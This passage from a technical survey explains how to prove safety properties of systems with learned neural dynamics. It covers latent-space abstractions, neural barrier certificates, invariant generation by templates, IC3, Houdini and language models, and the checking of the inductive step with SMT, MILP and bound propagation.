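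4. Mark the outside cell and every cell that touches the forbidden set, then keep marking any cell with an arrow to a marked cell until nothing changes.

Every step from an unmarked cell lands in an unmarked cell, and no unmarked cell contains a forbidden state. If the unmarked cells also cover the starting states, their union is an inductive invariant. Marking cells is the same procedure that turned "not 5" into "even" for the counter, except that it removes whole cells instead of single states.

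The arrows over-approximate the real steps. Suppose a number shrinks by 10% at each step, and one cell covers 0.5 to 0.6. Its successors range from 0.45 to 0.54, so the cell gets an arrow to itself. The graph then contains a path that stays in the cell forever, although every real run leaves within two steps. This path does not affect a safety proof, but it blocks a proof that the system eventually reaches a goal.

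### A graph over latent states

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian build such a graph in a learned latent space with only two coordinates. They use recorded pairs of a physical state and its successor, without assuming a formula for the dynamics.

Reducing the number of coordinates makes the latent step set-valued. In one example, the state $(x, y)$ moves to $(x + y,\ 0.1x - y)$, and the encoder keeps only $z = x + y$. The next latent value is $(x + y) + (0.1x - y) = 1.1x$, which $z$ does not determine. If $z = 1$, the physical state could be $(1, 0)$, whose next latent value is 1.1, or $(0, 1)$, whose next latent value is 0. A sound latent model has to return every possible next value.

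Reed and colleagues handle this by adding an unobserved coordinate $c$ that accounts for differences within a fiber. The next latent state is then an ordinary function of $z$ and $c$. They fit this function with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives an error estimate with each prediction. In each latent coordinate, the successors of $z$ lie in the interval from the lowest to the highest prediction over all $c$, widened at both ends by the largest error.

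The physical regions also have to be mapped into the latent space. The encoder is a convex network, meaning that each output is a bowl-shaped function of the input. To encode a forbidden region, the method samples points from it, encodes them, takes their convex hull and widens it by a margin, so that it contains the whole encoded region with a stated confidence. For the goal, the method keeps only latent states that no physical state outside the goal maps to.

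They add three conditions to convexity: activations that always increase, a first layer that never merges two inputs, and weight matrices of full rank. They argue that every fiber is then connected, so the successor sets have no gaps. The conditions as stated do not guarantee this. The encoder $\log(1 + e^x) + \log(1 + e^{-x})$ meets all of them, yet it maps 2 and $-2$ to the same latent value and maps no number between them to that value. The successor model would still be sound, because it fills any gap and only becomes more cautious. The sampling step is more vulnerable because it assumes that the edge of an encoded region comes from the edge of the physical region. The same encoder violates this assumption on the interval from $-2$ to 2, where its lowest value occurs at 0. The paper mentions a slower method that bounds the encoded region without sampling.

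They verify that the system reaches a goal and avoids the forbidden regions until then. The table gives averages over five runs on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

| Physical system | Share of latent space proved | Time to build the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions | 99.999% | 495 s |
| 6 dimensions | 100% | 1,817 s |
| 6 dimensions, with an obstacle | 47% | 4,227 s |
| 26 dimensions | 48% | 6,239 s |

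The first two systems have no obstacle, and for the three-dimensional one we can prove by hand that no run leaves the domain. Each step rotates the first two coordinates by at most 26 degrees and multiplies all coordinates by 0.7, so the box where all coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1 is closed, like the shrinking square. Proving that runs reach the goal is harder. In the original six-dimensional space, a coarse graph took 3,064 seconds and proved that no run leaves the domain, but it proved that runs reach the goal only for cells already in it. Cells where the state moved slowly had arrows to themselves, and the two-dimensional encoding removed many of these loops by mixing slow and fast coordinates.

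The 26-dimensional system is a robot controlled by a neural network, with two position coordinates and 24 laser distance readings. Because the obstacles are fixed, the robot's position determines the readings, so two latent coordinates can hold nearly all the relevant information. The result is useful for robots with many redundant sensors, but it doesn't show that 26 independent variables could be compressed into two. If a world model needs 26 latent coordinates, the graph again has $10^{26}$ cells.

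The proved cells are not an inductive invariant, because the claim doesn't cover what happens after the robot reaches the goal. To prove permanent safety, one would apply the marking procedure to the same graph without a goal. Reed and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99.99%, which covers the sampling of regions. The proof also assumes that the latent dynamics are in, or extremely close to, the class of functions that the Gaussian process can represent, which no finite set of recordings can confirm. The method does not yet handle random noise in the dynamics.

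### Replacing the dynamics with a simpler network

In *Neural Abstractions* (2022), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe keep all the coordinates and simplify the dynamics. Their systems move in continuous time, with velocity $f(x)$ at state $x$. They train a small ReLU network $N$ to approximate $f$ and use CEGIS with an SMT solver to prove that $\lVert f(x) - N(x) \rVert$ never exceeds a chosen bound $\epsilon$ in a region $X$. The abstract model has velocity $N(x) + d$, where $d$ is any disturbance of size at most $\epsilon$.

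Every run of the original system in $X$ is then also a run of the abstract model, because $f(x)$ equals $N(x)$ plus a difference of size at most $\epsilon$. Any safety proof for the abstract model therefore holds for the original system. An inductive invariant of the abstract model is also an inductive invariant of the original system, provided it lies inside $X$.

The simplification helps because $N$ is linear wherever the same ReLUs are active. A network with 26 ReLUs has 67 million possible on-off patterns, but only 8 occurred for a model of a jet engine. Abate and colleagues passed these linear pieces to an existing verifier and compared the results with Flow*, a tool that works on the nonlinear dynamics directly. On the jet engine, Flow* took 1.3 seconds and the neural abstraction took 215. On another model, Flow*'s error grew too large before it had covered one unit of time, while the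 neural abstraction gave a proof in 308 seconds. On three further models, Flow* produced no result, and the neural abstraction took under a minute for each.

These proofs cover at most two units of time, and the models have few dimensions. Most of the computing time goes into certifying the error bound. If $f$ were a learned world model, the solver would have to handle two networks together. Abate writes in his 2025 overview that current algorithms build either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly, and he presents certificates as a way to avoid building a finite abstraction.

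### Systems that preserve order

Certificates can cover state spaces with thousands of dimensions when the dynamics have a helpful structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) assume that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any coordinate of the state or input never lowers any coordinate of the next state. In their freeway model, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars anywhere at the next step. They also assume that raising any coordinate of a forbidden state gives another forbidden state. This holds, for example, when the forbidden states are those where traffic density exceeds a congestion threshold.

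In a box with lowest corner $l$ and highest corner $h$, every state has a successor no higher than $f(h)$ in any coordinate. If the barrier function $B$ also never decreases when a coordinate rises, then $B(f(h))$ is an upper limit on $B$ for all those successors. When the candidate invariant is the set where $B \le 0$, a box with $B(l) > 0$ lies entirely outside it and needs no check. For any other box, it is enough to confirm that $B(f(h)) \le 0$. The check uses only two corners, however many dimensions the box has, and where inputs vary it uses their extreme values in the same way.

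In the simplest case, all coordinates are non-negative and the candidate contains every state at or below some vector $b$. A single evaluation showing that $f(b) \le b$ then proves closure. Alavi and colleagues prove that every safe system that meets their two assumptions has a monotone certificate, so requiring $B$ to be monotone does not exclude any of these systems.

They trained a network that is monotone by design to serve as $B$, and evaluated the dynamics only through a simulator. In the largest case, a network of oscillators with 13,659 states, they trained a controller and a certificate together in 787 seconds using 13,666 simulator queries. On a model of animal populations, their method took 10.1 seconds with 100 species, while an existing counterexample-guided tool took 47.5 seconds with two species and did not finish within 12 hours with three.

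The number of queries grows in proportion to the dimension only if the number of boxes stays fixed, which it may not. For a two-dimensional traffic model, four boxes were too few, and the proof needed 103,000. The proof for a 1,000-dimensional freeway model used k-induction over 50,000 steps instead of a single step, which allowed the boxes to stay coarse and safety to be certified in 542 seconds.

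None of these systems has learned latent dynamics. A network with non-negative weights and increasing activations is monotone, but ordinary training does not push a world model toward such weights. Even the 45-degree rotation is not monotone, because raising $y$ lowers the next $x$. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual construction tracks a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, so it uses boxes again, and for the rotation those boxes widen by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ at every step.

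## Generating candidate invariants

Boxes around the rotating square kept growing, while a disc stayed closed, so someone has to propose a suitable shape before any check can succeed. Methods for proposing one range from solving for a few numbers in a fixed formula to asking a language model. A poor proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every candidate must pass the same three checks.

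### Templates with unknown coefficients

A template is a formula with some unknown numbers. An engineer chooses the formula, writes the three conditions as constraints on the unknown numbers, and runs a solver to find values that satisfy the constraints.

Suppose a latent state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9:

$$x' = 0.9\,\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y' = 0.9\,\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}$$

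Both coordinates start between $-1$ and 1, and the claim is that $y$ stays below 1.5.

We can first try a box with sides of width $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its image after one step spans $0.9(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ in each coordinate, and fits inside the box only if that span is at most $w_1$ and at most $w_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $1.27(w_1+w_2) \le w_1+w_2$, which holds only when both widths are zero, so no box of positive width is inductive, wherever its centre lies.

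Now take the template $x^2 + ky^2 \le c$, an ellipse with two open numbers. The conditions become:

- **Start:** the left side is largest at the corners of the starting box, so $1 + k \le c$.
- **Forbidden set:** the highest point of the ellipse has $y = \sqrt{c/k}$, so $c < 2.25k$.
- **Step:** $0.405\left[(x-y)^2 + k(x+y)^2\right] \le x^2 + ky^2$ for all $x$ and $y$.

The step condition holds when $k$ is between about 0.74 and 1.35. The other two conditions together require $k > 0.8$, so any $k$ between 0.8 and about 1.35 works with a suitable $c$. The simplest choice is $k = 1$ and $c = 2$, which gives the disc of radius $\sqrt2$. The disc contains the starting box, whose corners lie on its edge. Each step brings every point 10% closer to the centre, so no step leaves the disc. The disc's highest point is at about 1.414, which proves the claim.

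The step condition was easy to impose for all $x$ and $y$ because the step is linear. In more dimensions, the unknown coefficients form a matrix, and the condition is still linear in its entries, so standard convex optimisation can find them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each piece adds its own constraint. When there are many pieces, it is more practical to fit the coefficients to sampled transitions and then have the checker test whether the condition holds for all transitions.

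Templates still suit neural networks in some ways. They have few unknowns, so a modest sample is enough to fit them, and they add only a short formula to the network the checker has to handle. Near a resting state of the system, a smooth network behaves almost linearly, so an ellipse computed from the linear approximation is a sensible first guess. But a person has to choose the template's shape. In the cruise-control example of Bacci and colleagues, boxes and octagons both failed before they found a template that worked, which limited the gap between the cars.

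### Learning from states and pairs of states

A learner can also build the candidate from examples. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, describe the ICE framework, in which a learner proposes a candidate and a teacher, usually an SMT solver, looks for an error. The teacher answers with one of three kinds of example:

- A positive example is a state that the candidate has to contain, such as a starting state.
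- A negative example is a state that it has to exclude, such as a forbidden one.
- An implication example is a pair $(s, s')$ in which $s'$ can follow $s$. A candidate that contains $s$ must also contain $s'$.

The modulo-8 counter shows why the pairs are necessary. The candidate {0, 2} fails because 2 leads to 4. A learner that uses only positive and negative labels must then mark either 2 as bad or 4 as good, and the failed check does not show which label is correct. If the learner always marks the first state as bad, it drops 2. The next candidate, {0}, fails because 0 leads to 2, so the learner marks 0 as bad. But 0 is the starting state and must be good, so the learner has contradictory data even though the system is safe.

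The opposite rule, always marking the successor as good, also fails. The candidate "neither 3 nor 5" contains 1, which leads to 3. A learner following this rule adds 3 and then has to add 5, which is forbidden. Keeping the pairs (2, 4) and (1, 3) avoids both mistakes because they record only what the check established. The set of even numbers satisfies both pairs, since it contains 2 and 4 and excludes 1 and 3.

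This method needs no formula for the step, because one evaluation of the latent dynamics gives a pair consisting of a state and its successor. The learner therefore works the same way for a neural network as for a program loop. However, pairs from recorded runs add little. Every state on a run from the starting set is reachable, so the invariant must contain it, and the pair amounts to two positive examples. The informative pairs start at states that no run visits but the candidate wrongly includes, and finding them requires a checker or sampling near the candidate's edge. With real-valued states, each pair constrains only two points, so the learner may keep proposing slightly different wrong boundaries forever.

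### Building the set one clause at a time

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, avoids guessing the whole invariant at once. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, credit it to a 2011 paper by Bradley. The algorithm keeps a list of sets $F_0, F_1, \dots$ called frames. $F_0$ is the starting set, and $F_i$ contains at least every state that the system can reach within $i$ steps. Each later frame begins as the set of all states that are not forbidden, and the algorithm shrinks it as follows:

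1. Find a state in the last frame that has a forbidden successor.
2. Look for a predecessor of that state in the previous frame, then for a predecessor of the predecessor, and so on. If this trail reaches $F_0$, it is a real run into the forbidden set, and the system is unsafe.
3. If a state on the trail has no predecessor in the previous frame, add a clause that excludes it. A clause is a simple condition, and a good one excludes many other states too.
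4. When the last frame has no more states with forbidden successors, add a new frame and copy into it every clause that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring frames are now equal, they are an inductive invariant.

For the counter, $F_0$ is {0} and $F_1$ is "not 5". The state 3 leads to 5, and its only predecessor, 1, is not in $F_0$, so the algorithm needs a clause that excludes 3. The clause "not 3" would be enough, but the algorithm would then have to exclude 1 and 7 separately. In binary, 3 is 011. Ignoring the first two digits gives the clause "the last digit is not 1", which also excludes 1, 5 and 7. This clause holds at 0 and after any step from 0, so the algorithm may add it to $F_1$. The algorithm can then copy the clause to $F_2$, which makes the two frames agree. It has found the invariant, the even numbers, after examining only the state 3.

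Clauses can also depend on one another. Suppose $x$ starts at 0 and $y$ at 1, and each step adds $y$ to $x$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. The condition $x \ge 0$ is not inductive alone, because it allows $x = 0$ and $y = -1$. Once $y \ge 0$ is in place, it passes. Fan and colleagues call such an ordered list a lemma sequence. Each lemma $\psi_j$ has to hold at the start, and for every step from $s$ to $s'$ it has to satisfy

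$$\psi_1(s) \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_j(s) \Rightarrow \psi_j(s')$$

If the step is a neural network, a solver must answer each predecessor query by finding an input in one set whose output lies in another. Solvers can do this for small networks, but IC3 makes a great many such queries. With real-valued states, each query also returns only a single point, and excluding one point makes almost no progress. IC3 could generalise easily from the counter's states because they were made of binary digits. The discrete codes in the second generation of Dreamer would allow something similar, since a clause can leave out most of the 32 variables. Dreamer's recurrent memory is real-valued, so IC3 would need some other way to generalise from a bad point to a bad region.

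### Pruning a pool of guesses

When guesses are plentiful but unreliable, we can start with all of them and delete the ones that fail. The algorithm known as Houdini works like this:

1. Collect a pool of simple conditions and delete any that fails at a starting state.
2. Among the states that meet all the remaining conditions, look for one with a successor that breaks some of them.
3. Delete the broken conditions and repeat the search.
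4. When the search finds nothing, the remaining conditions describe a set that no step can leave. Check that it excludes the forbidden states.

For the counter, the pool could contain "even", "at most 4", "not 3" and "not 5", which together allow 0, 2 and 4. Since 4 leads to 6, the algorithm deletes "at most 4". The other three conditions remain and prove the claim. "Not 5" failed when it was the whole candidate, but it passes here because "even" excludes 3, which leads to 5. Without "even" in the pool, the algorithm would delete every condition, because it can't add new ones.

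Houdini never deletes a condition that belongs to a valid invariant built from the pool. If some of the conditions are inductive together, every state that meets all the remaining conditions also meets these, and so do its successors. The algorithm finishes quickly because each failed check removes at least one condition.

If we start in the rotating system with only the conditions that $x$ and $y$ each stay between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, the corner $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ moves to $(0, 1.8)$. This breaks the upper limit on $y$, and the other limits then fail as well. If we add the conditions that $x+y$ and $x-y$ stay between $-2$ and $2$, the set becomes a regular octagon. A 45-degree rotation maps this octagon onto itself and the scaling shrinks it, so all the conditions still hold after each step and the claim follows.

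One could build a pool of candidate invariants for a world model by recording rollouts, choosing a few hundred directions in latent space, and guessing that the state never goes much further in any direction than it did in the recordings. These conditions are linear, which suits solvers for ReLU networks, and the pool's size limits the number of searches. However, Houdini deletes a bound that is slightly too tight instead of loosening it, and each deletion enlarges the set of allowed states, which can cause more deletions.

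### Training a network to be the invariant

Using a neural network as the barrier function $B$ removes the need to choose a template. Training requires a loss that falls to zero when the conditions hold at the sampled states. Let $S$, $U$ and $D$ be samples of starting states, forbidden states and the states where the step condition applies. A typical loss is

$$\sum_{x \in S}\max(0, B(x)+m) + \sum_{x \in U}\max(0, m-B(x)) + \sum_{x \in D}\max(0, B(f(x))-\lambda B(x)+m)$$

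The loss terms penalise starting states outside the set, forbidden states inside it, and steps on which $B$ rises too much. The margin $m$ allows for some error between samples. If the dynamics $f$ are also a network, the training software can compute gradients through both $B$ and $f$, so learned dynamics are no harder to train against than a formula.

The choice of $\lambda$ affects whether training can succeed. At the centre of the rotating system the state never moves, so $B(f(x)) = B(x)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the third term equals $m$ at that point for every $B$, so the loss cannot reach zero if the sample includes it. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the function $x^2 + y^2 - 2.1$ gives zero loss for a margin of 0.1. Zero loss shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled points, so the trained network still has to go through the CEGIS loop.

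*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) trains small networks with a constraint solver instead of gradients to verify hardware designs. The states are integers in registers, and the step is the circuit's update rule. The paper also proves liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The usual proof uses a ranking function, a number that falls whenever the system makes progress and cannot fall forever.

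Their method combines the two kinds of proof in one function $V$ with a threshold $\kappa$. It first builds an automaton that reads a run and visits a marked state infinitely often exactly when the run violates the specification. The invariant is the set where $V \le \kappa$. Within it, $V$ must never rise and must fall by at least 1 on each step from a marked state. Since $V$ takes finitely many whole-number values, it can fall only finitely often, so every run visits marked states only finitely often and satisfies the specification. For a pure safety property, a violation leaves the automaton in a marked state permanently. $V$ would then have to fall forever, which is impossible, so the invariant must exclude every such state.

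In the paper's example, a counter rises from 0, signal $a$ is on while the counter is below 60, and signal $b$ comes on at 60. The specification is that $a$ stays on until $b$ comes on. The rank, defined as 61 minus the counter, falls by 1 at each step until $b$ comes on, and the threshold excludes the unreachable states in which $a$ turned off too early.

The learner starts with no data and a linear function for each automaton state. A mixed-integer linear programming solver finds coefficients that satisfy every example so far, and a second solver checks the result against the whole circuit and returns counterexamples. If no coefficients fit, the learner adds a hidden unit and tries again, for up to five attempts. Each counterexample to the step condition is a pair of states with the requirement that if the first is inside, the second has an equal or lower value. This is an implication example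 that also compares the states' values.

Giacobbe and colleagues ran 634 tasks with a limit of five hours each. Their method solved 190 of the 206 pure safety tasks, and all 16 failures came from one of the eleven designs. The model checkers ABC and nuXmv solved all 206. Neural invariants therefore offered no advantage for safety alone on these circuits, where the competing tools build on decades of work. On the 209 tasks that combined safety and liveness, the neural method solved 172, compared with 154 for nuXmv, the next best. The hidden units helped, since linear functions alone solved 48% of all the tasks and the full method solved 87%.

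The learning step of this method would work with a learned world model, because it needs only pairs of states. The checking step requires the circuit to be code that a solver can analyse exactly. If a learned model replaced the circuit, the solver would have to analyse the dynamics network and the invariant network together. The method's trained networks also use integer weights and inputs, whereas latent vectors usually contain real numbers.

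### Language models as proposers

Language models can read a program and suggest conditions that a fixed template would miss. The simplest approach is to ask for the whole invariant and check the answer. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) tested this in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* on 210 loop problems with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-large. They counted a problem as solved if any of 50 answers passed the check. GPT-4o solved 40% of the problems without instructions and 49% with written advice on what an invariant must satisfy. Asking for a separate formula for each condition and then combining them solved at most 8%.

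Showing GPT-4o two similar problems with their solutions raised its score to 76%. Adding the written advice gave 78%, but this figure leaves out the 53% of prompts that exceeded the length limit. The examples may also have made some problems too easy. In one pair that the paper prints, the example and the question have the same starting values and loop, but the example's goal is slightly stronger, so any correct solution to the example also solves the question.

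The models were much worse at repairing wrong invariants. GPT-4o corrected 6% of them when Akhond and colleagues gave it the name of the failed condition, and 16% when they gave it specific variable values that caused the failure.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give the language model a different kind of feedback. In their example, a variable $a$ starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 in each of $m$ rounds, and $j$ counts the rounds from 1. The goal is to prove that $a$ ends between $-m$ and $m$. The model proposed $-(j-1) \le a \le j-1$ and $j \ge 1$. Both conditions are correct, but the proof also needs $j \le m+1$.

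Their tool, LORIS, prompted the model to prove that its invariant was sufficient. The model argued that when the loop ends, $j > m$ and therefore $j = m+1$. A second model session translated this step into a formula, and an SMT solver rejected it because $j$ could be larger than $m+1$. After LORIS reported the faulty step, the model added the missing upper bound on $j$. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps and found 90 correct. A bad translation can mislead the model, but it cannot make a false invariant pass, because a separate program verifier checks the final answer. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs. For 140 of those programs, the model's first attempt failed in every run, so it needed feedback to solve them.

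LimICE, by Fan and colleagues, uses the language model only to write basic conditions such as $x \le n$. A search program combines these into lemmas and adds a lemma to the sequence if it holds at the start and passes the step check given the earlier ones. The program can then discard negative examples that the new lemma excludes and implication examples whose first state it excludes, since neither can constrain later lemmas. If the search runs out of options, a decision-tree learner from the ICE family tries to supply the missing part. With a 7-billion-parameter model in place of DeepSeek V3.2, LimICE still solved 326 of 367 linear problems, down from 349. On 50 nonlinear problems, the number solved fell from 47 to 32, partly because the decision trees can use only linear conditions.

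Cao and colleagues' tool IC3Syn keeps the frames of IC3 and uses a language model to propose clauses. One test was a protocol in which several computers agree whether to commit or abort a transaction. In the first bad state, an abort order had been sent to one computer while the abort flag was off. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 15 clauses, and IC3Syn accepted one under which the abort order has gone to either none of the computers or all of them. The search took 171 seconds and two calls to the model. When the same model had to write the complete invariant, it failed 44 times before the time limit.

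If the model's clauses don't help, IC3Syn directly excludes the bad states it has found, so the search still finishes for a fixed number of computers. This gives an invariant only for that small instance. To cover any number of computers, Cao and colleagues had language-model agents write proofs for a separate proof checker, and the proofs succeeded for all 29 protocols. The hardest protocol models how MongoDB's servers agree on a leader while the group's membership changes. Finding its invariant took 4,525 seconds, and the proof was more than 3,000 lines long.

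| Tool and problems | Solved | Best tool without a language model | Best language-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Syn, 29 protocols | 29 | 26 | 23 |
| LimICE, 367 linear loops | 349 | 263 | 311 |
| LimICE, 50 nonlinear loops | 47 | 20 | 38 |
| LORIS, 460 C programs | 445 | not tested | 414 |

For IC3Syn, the last column gives the result for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash solved 27 protocols when used inside IC3Syn, so IC3Syn's algorithm contributed more than the stronger model did. IC3PO, which uses no language model, was often faster on the protocols it could solve.

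### From readable programs to network weights

All of these language-model results concern programs or protocols that people wrote, and the tools rely heavily on the text. LimICE starts from the conditions in the program's branches and goal. IC3Syn puts the full specification in its prompt, along with patterns extracted from it. In the MongoDB protocol, a model can plausibly generate the clause equating a primary server's configuration term with its current term from the variable names. Latent dynamics have no such names, and their entries can be misleading even when the behaviour is simple.

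The rotating system shows this. Training does not favour one set of latent coordinates over another that carries the same information, so the network might store $u = x + 2y$ and $v = y$ instead of $x$ and $y$. The same step then becomes

$$u' = 1.909u - 3.182v, \qquad v' = 0.636u - 0.636v$$

Nothing here looks like a rotation, and the large coefficients suggest the state grows. The disc has become the tilted ellipse $u^2 - 4uv + 5v^2 \le 2$. An optimiser with a general quadratic template finds this ellipse as easily as the disc, because it doesn't rely on recognising the pattern. A language model would be more useful for choosing the template or writing the code that runs the optimiser than for reading the weights.

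The failures of LORIS suggest another difficulty. In one program, the proof depended on showing that a branch could never run, but the model repeatedly tried to repair conditions for that branch. Every ReLU is also a branch, and which combinations of branches can occur depends on all the weights together. Cao and colleagues' method of generalizing from a small instance to any number of computers also has no clear equivalent for latent vectors. Their computers all follow the same rules, so an invariant for a few can suggest one for many, but a latent vector usually has a fixed length and coordinates with different roles.

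The results carry over most directly to world models written as program code. A short program could also stand in for a neural network if someone bounds the difference between them, as Abate and colleagues did with their neural abstractions. In the rotating system, one step maps the disc of radius 1.414 into a disc of radius 1.273. If a network's output stays within 0.14 of the rotating system's output throughout the larger disc, that disc is also an inductive invariant of the network. A language model could find the invariant from the short program, but a solver would still have to prove the 0.14 bound using the network's weights.

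## Checking the inductive step when a neural network is inside it

Conditions 1 and 3 only compare the candidate with the starting set and the forbidden set, so they are usually easy to check. Condition 2 is harder because it has to hold at every state in the candidate, and each step runs a neural network.

### The query

Verifiers check condition 2 by searching for a violation. Let $V$ be the candidate, $D$ the permitted actions and disturbances, and $f$ the function that computes the next state, including the policy network if there is one. The query is whether the following formula has a solution:

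$$z \in V, \quad d \in D, \quad f(z,d) \notin V$$

If there is no solution, no step leaves $V$ and condition 2 holds. If there is a solution, $z$ is a counterexample to induction, and either the candidate, the network or the claim has to change. A verifier may also return "unknown", in which case $V$ remains only a candidate.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two properties by which researchers classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A safety proof needs only soundness. But a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, so a useful verifier must also be complete, or close to it.

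The shape of $V$ affects how hard the query is. A box with $n$ coordinates has $2n$ faces, and the verifier must show that no successor lies beyond any of them. If a barrier function $B$ defines the candidate, the query becomes $B(z) \le 0$ and $B(f(z,d)) > 0$. When $B$ is also a network, the solver must reason about two copies of $B$ as well as the dynamics.

### A check by hand

Take a single latent number $z$ with the step

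$$z' = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$$

and the candidate $-1 \le z \le 1$. The step computes the absolute value of $z$, so the candidate is inductive. A verifier doesn't recognise the absolute value, however, and has to work through the network.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation and the method that requires the least computation. It computes guaranteed output ranges layer by layer. For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This range isn't inside the candidate invariant, so the check fails.

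The value 2 would require $z$ to be 1 in the first term and $-1$ in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it forgets that both terms use the same $z$. We can recover some of the lost information by splitting the candidate at 0:

- For $z$ between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so $z'$ lies between 0 and 1.
- For $z$ between $-1$ and 0, the first term is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so $z'$ again lies between 0 and 1.

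The two halves cover the candidate, and all their successors lie inside it, so condition 2 holds and no state leaves the candidate. The first attempt neither proved this nor found a state that leaves, so its result was "unknown".

### Solving the query exactly

An SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases. If $y = \text{ReLU}(x)$, then either $x \le 0$ and $y = 0$, or $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$. Once a case is chosen for every ReLU, the whole network is linear, so the solver only has to decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution.

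The step above has two ReLUs, so there are four on/off combinations. If both are on or both are off, $z$ must be 0, and so is $z'$. If only the first is on, $z' = z$, which can't exceed 1 because $z$ doesn't. If only the second is on, $z' = -z$, and the same argument applies. $z'$ stays in the candidate in every case, so the query has no solution.

For a ReLU network with linear constraints, this method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. But two hidden layers of 32 units each have $2^{64}$ combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers rule out many of these at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so the worst case is still exponential as far as anyone knows. Solvers for curved activations such as tanh are usually less exact. For example, dReal can prove that no solution exists, but when it reports a solution, this means only that one exists if the constraints are loosened by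 a small tolerance.

Mixed-integer linear programming replaces the two cases with a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. If $x$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,b, \quad y \le x - l(1-b)$$

The constraints force $y = x$ when $b = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $b = 0$. The verifier then maximises $z'$ and compares the result with the upper edge of the candidate invariant. In the worked example the maximum is 1, so no state passes the upper edge. A second optimisation checks the lower edge.

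The solver first lets $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. The maximum of this relaxed problem is never below the true maximum, so if it is within the candidate invariant, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and tries again. If it runs out of time, it may have proved only a weaker limit, such as $z' \le 1.3$, which leaves the answer "unknown".

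Both encodings are exact only for the function they encode. If an engineer replaces a curved activation with straight lines that enclose it, a result of "no violation" is still a proof, but a reported violation may not occur in the original network. Running the reported state through that network usually shows whether the violation is real, apart from rounding error.

### Bounds that keep track of the input

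Most current verifiers for large networks use bound propagation, but with lines instead of constant limits. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the standard formulas. If the input $x$ of a ReLU ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$0 \le \text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x - l)$$

In the worked example this gives $\text{ReLU}(z) \le (z+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-z) \le (1-z)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $z$ and leaves $z' \le 1$. Because linear bounds preserve how each term depends on $z$, they prove the candidate inductive without splitting.

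They can still be too loose. Consider $z' = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z - 0.5)$, which is 0 for negative $z$, rises to 1 at $z = 0.5$, and then stays at 1. The candidate from $-1$ to 1 is inductive again. The formulas bound the first term above by $z+1$ and the second ReLU below by 0, so they allow $z'$ to reach 2. If we split the interval at 0.5, the second ReLU is off on the left, and the bound there becomes $z' \le 2(z+1)/3 \le 1$. On the right, both ReLUs are on, and $z' = 2z - 2z + 1 = 1$ exactly.

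Branch and bound automates this process. It computes bounds for a region and moves on if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. Tools can split the range of an input or split on whether a particular ReLU is on. Splitting on ReLUs eventually makes a ReLU network linear in every region, so the method can be complete if each linear region is solved exactly. Szász and colleagues note that much or all of the work can run on a graphics processor, which makes it much faster.

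Splitting the inputs into smaller pieces may never complete the proof. Suppose a network computes $z' = 2z - z$, with the two terms in separate units, and we use interval arithmetic to check the candidate invariant $-1 \le z \le 1$. The topmost piece, of width $w$, runs from $1-w$ to 1. Its computed upper bound is $2 - (1-w) = 1 + w$, which exceeds 1 however small $w$ is. If the step also shrinks the result by 10%, the bound becomes $0.9(1+w)$, and pieces of width 0.1 are narrow enough. Linear bounds would cancel the two terms, but they can fail in the same way when the activations are curved. A candidate is therefore much easier to verify if all its successor states lie some distance inside its boundary.

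An "unknown" result from branch and bound means some regions were still undecided when time or memory ran out. The proofs for the other regions still hold, so a slower exact solver could work on just the undecided ones.

### Separating the network from its surroundings

These methods check a network, but a step often combines a network with ordinary equations of motion. In work first published in 2023, Zhou and Tripakis found that the SMT solver Z3 accepted the whole query but was too slow for large networks. Specialised verifiers could bound large networks but couldn't express a rule such as $x' = x + 0.1a$, which adds a multiple of the network's output $a$ to its input $x$. Random disturbances were also an obstacle, because these verifiers are designed for deterministic functions.

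Their solution puts an intermediate condition, which they call a bridge predicate, between the network and its environment. It has to satisfy two requirements:

1. For every state in the candidate, the state together with the network's output satisfies the bridge.
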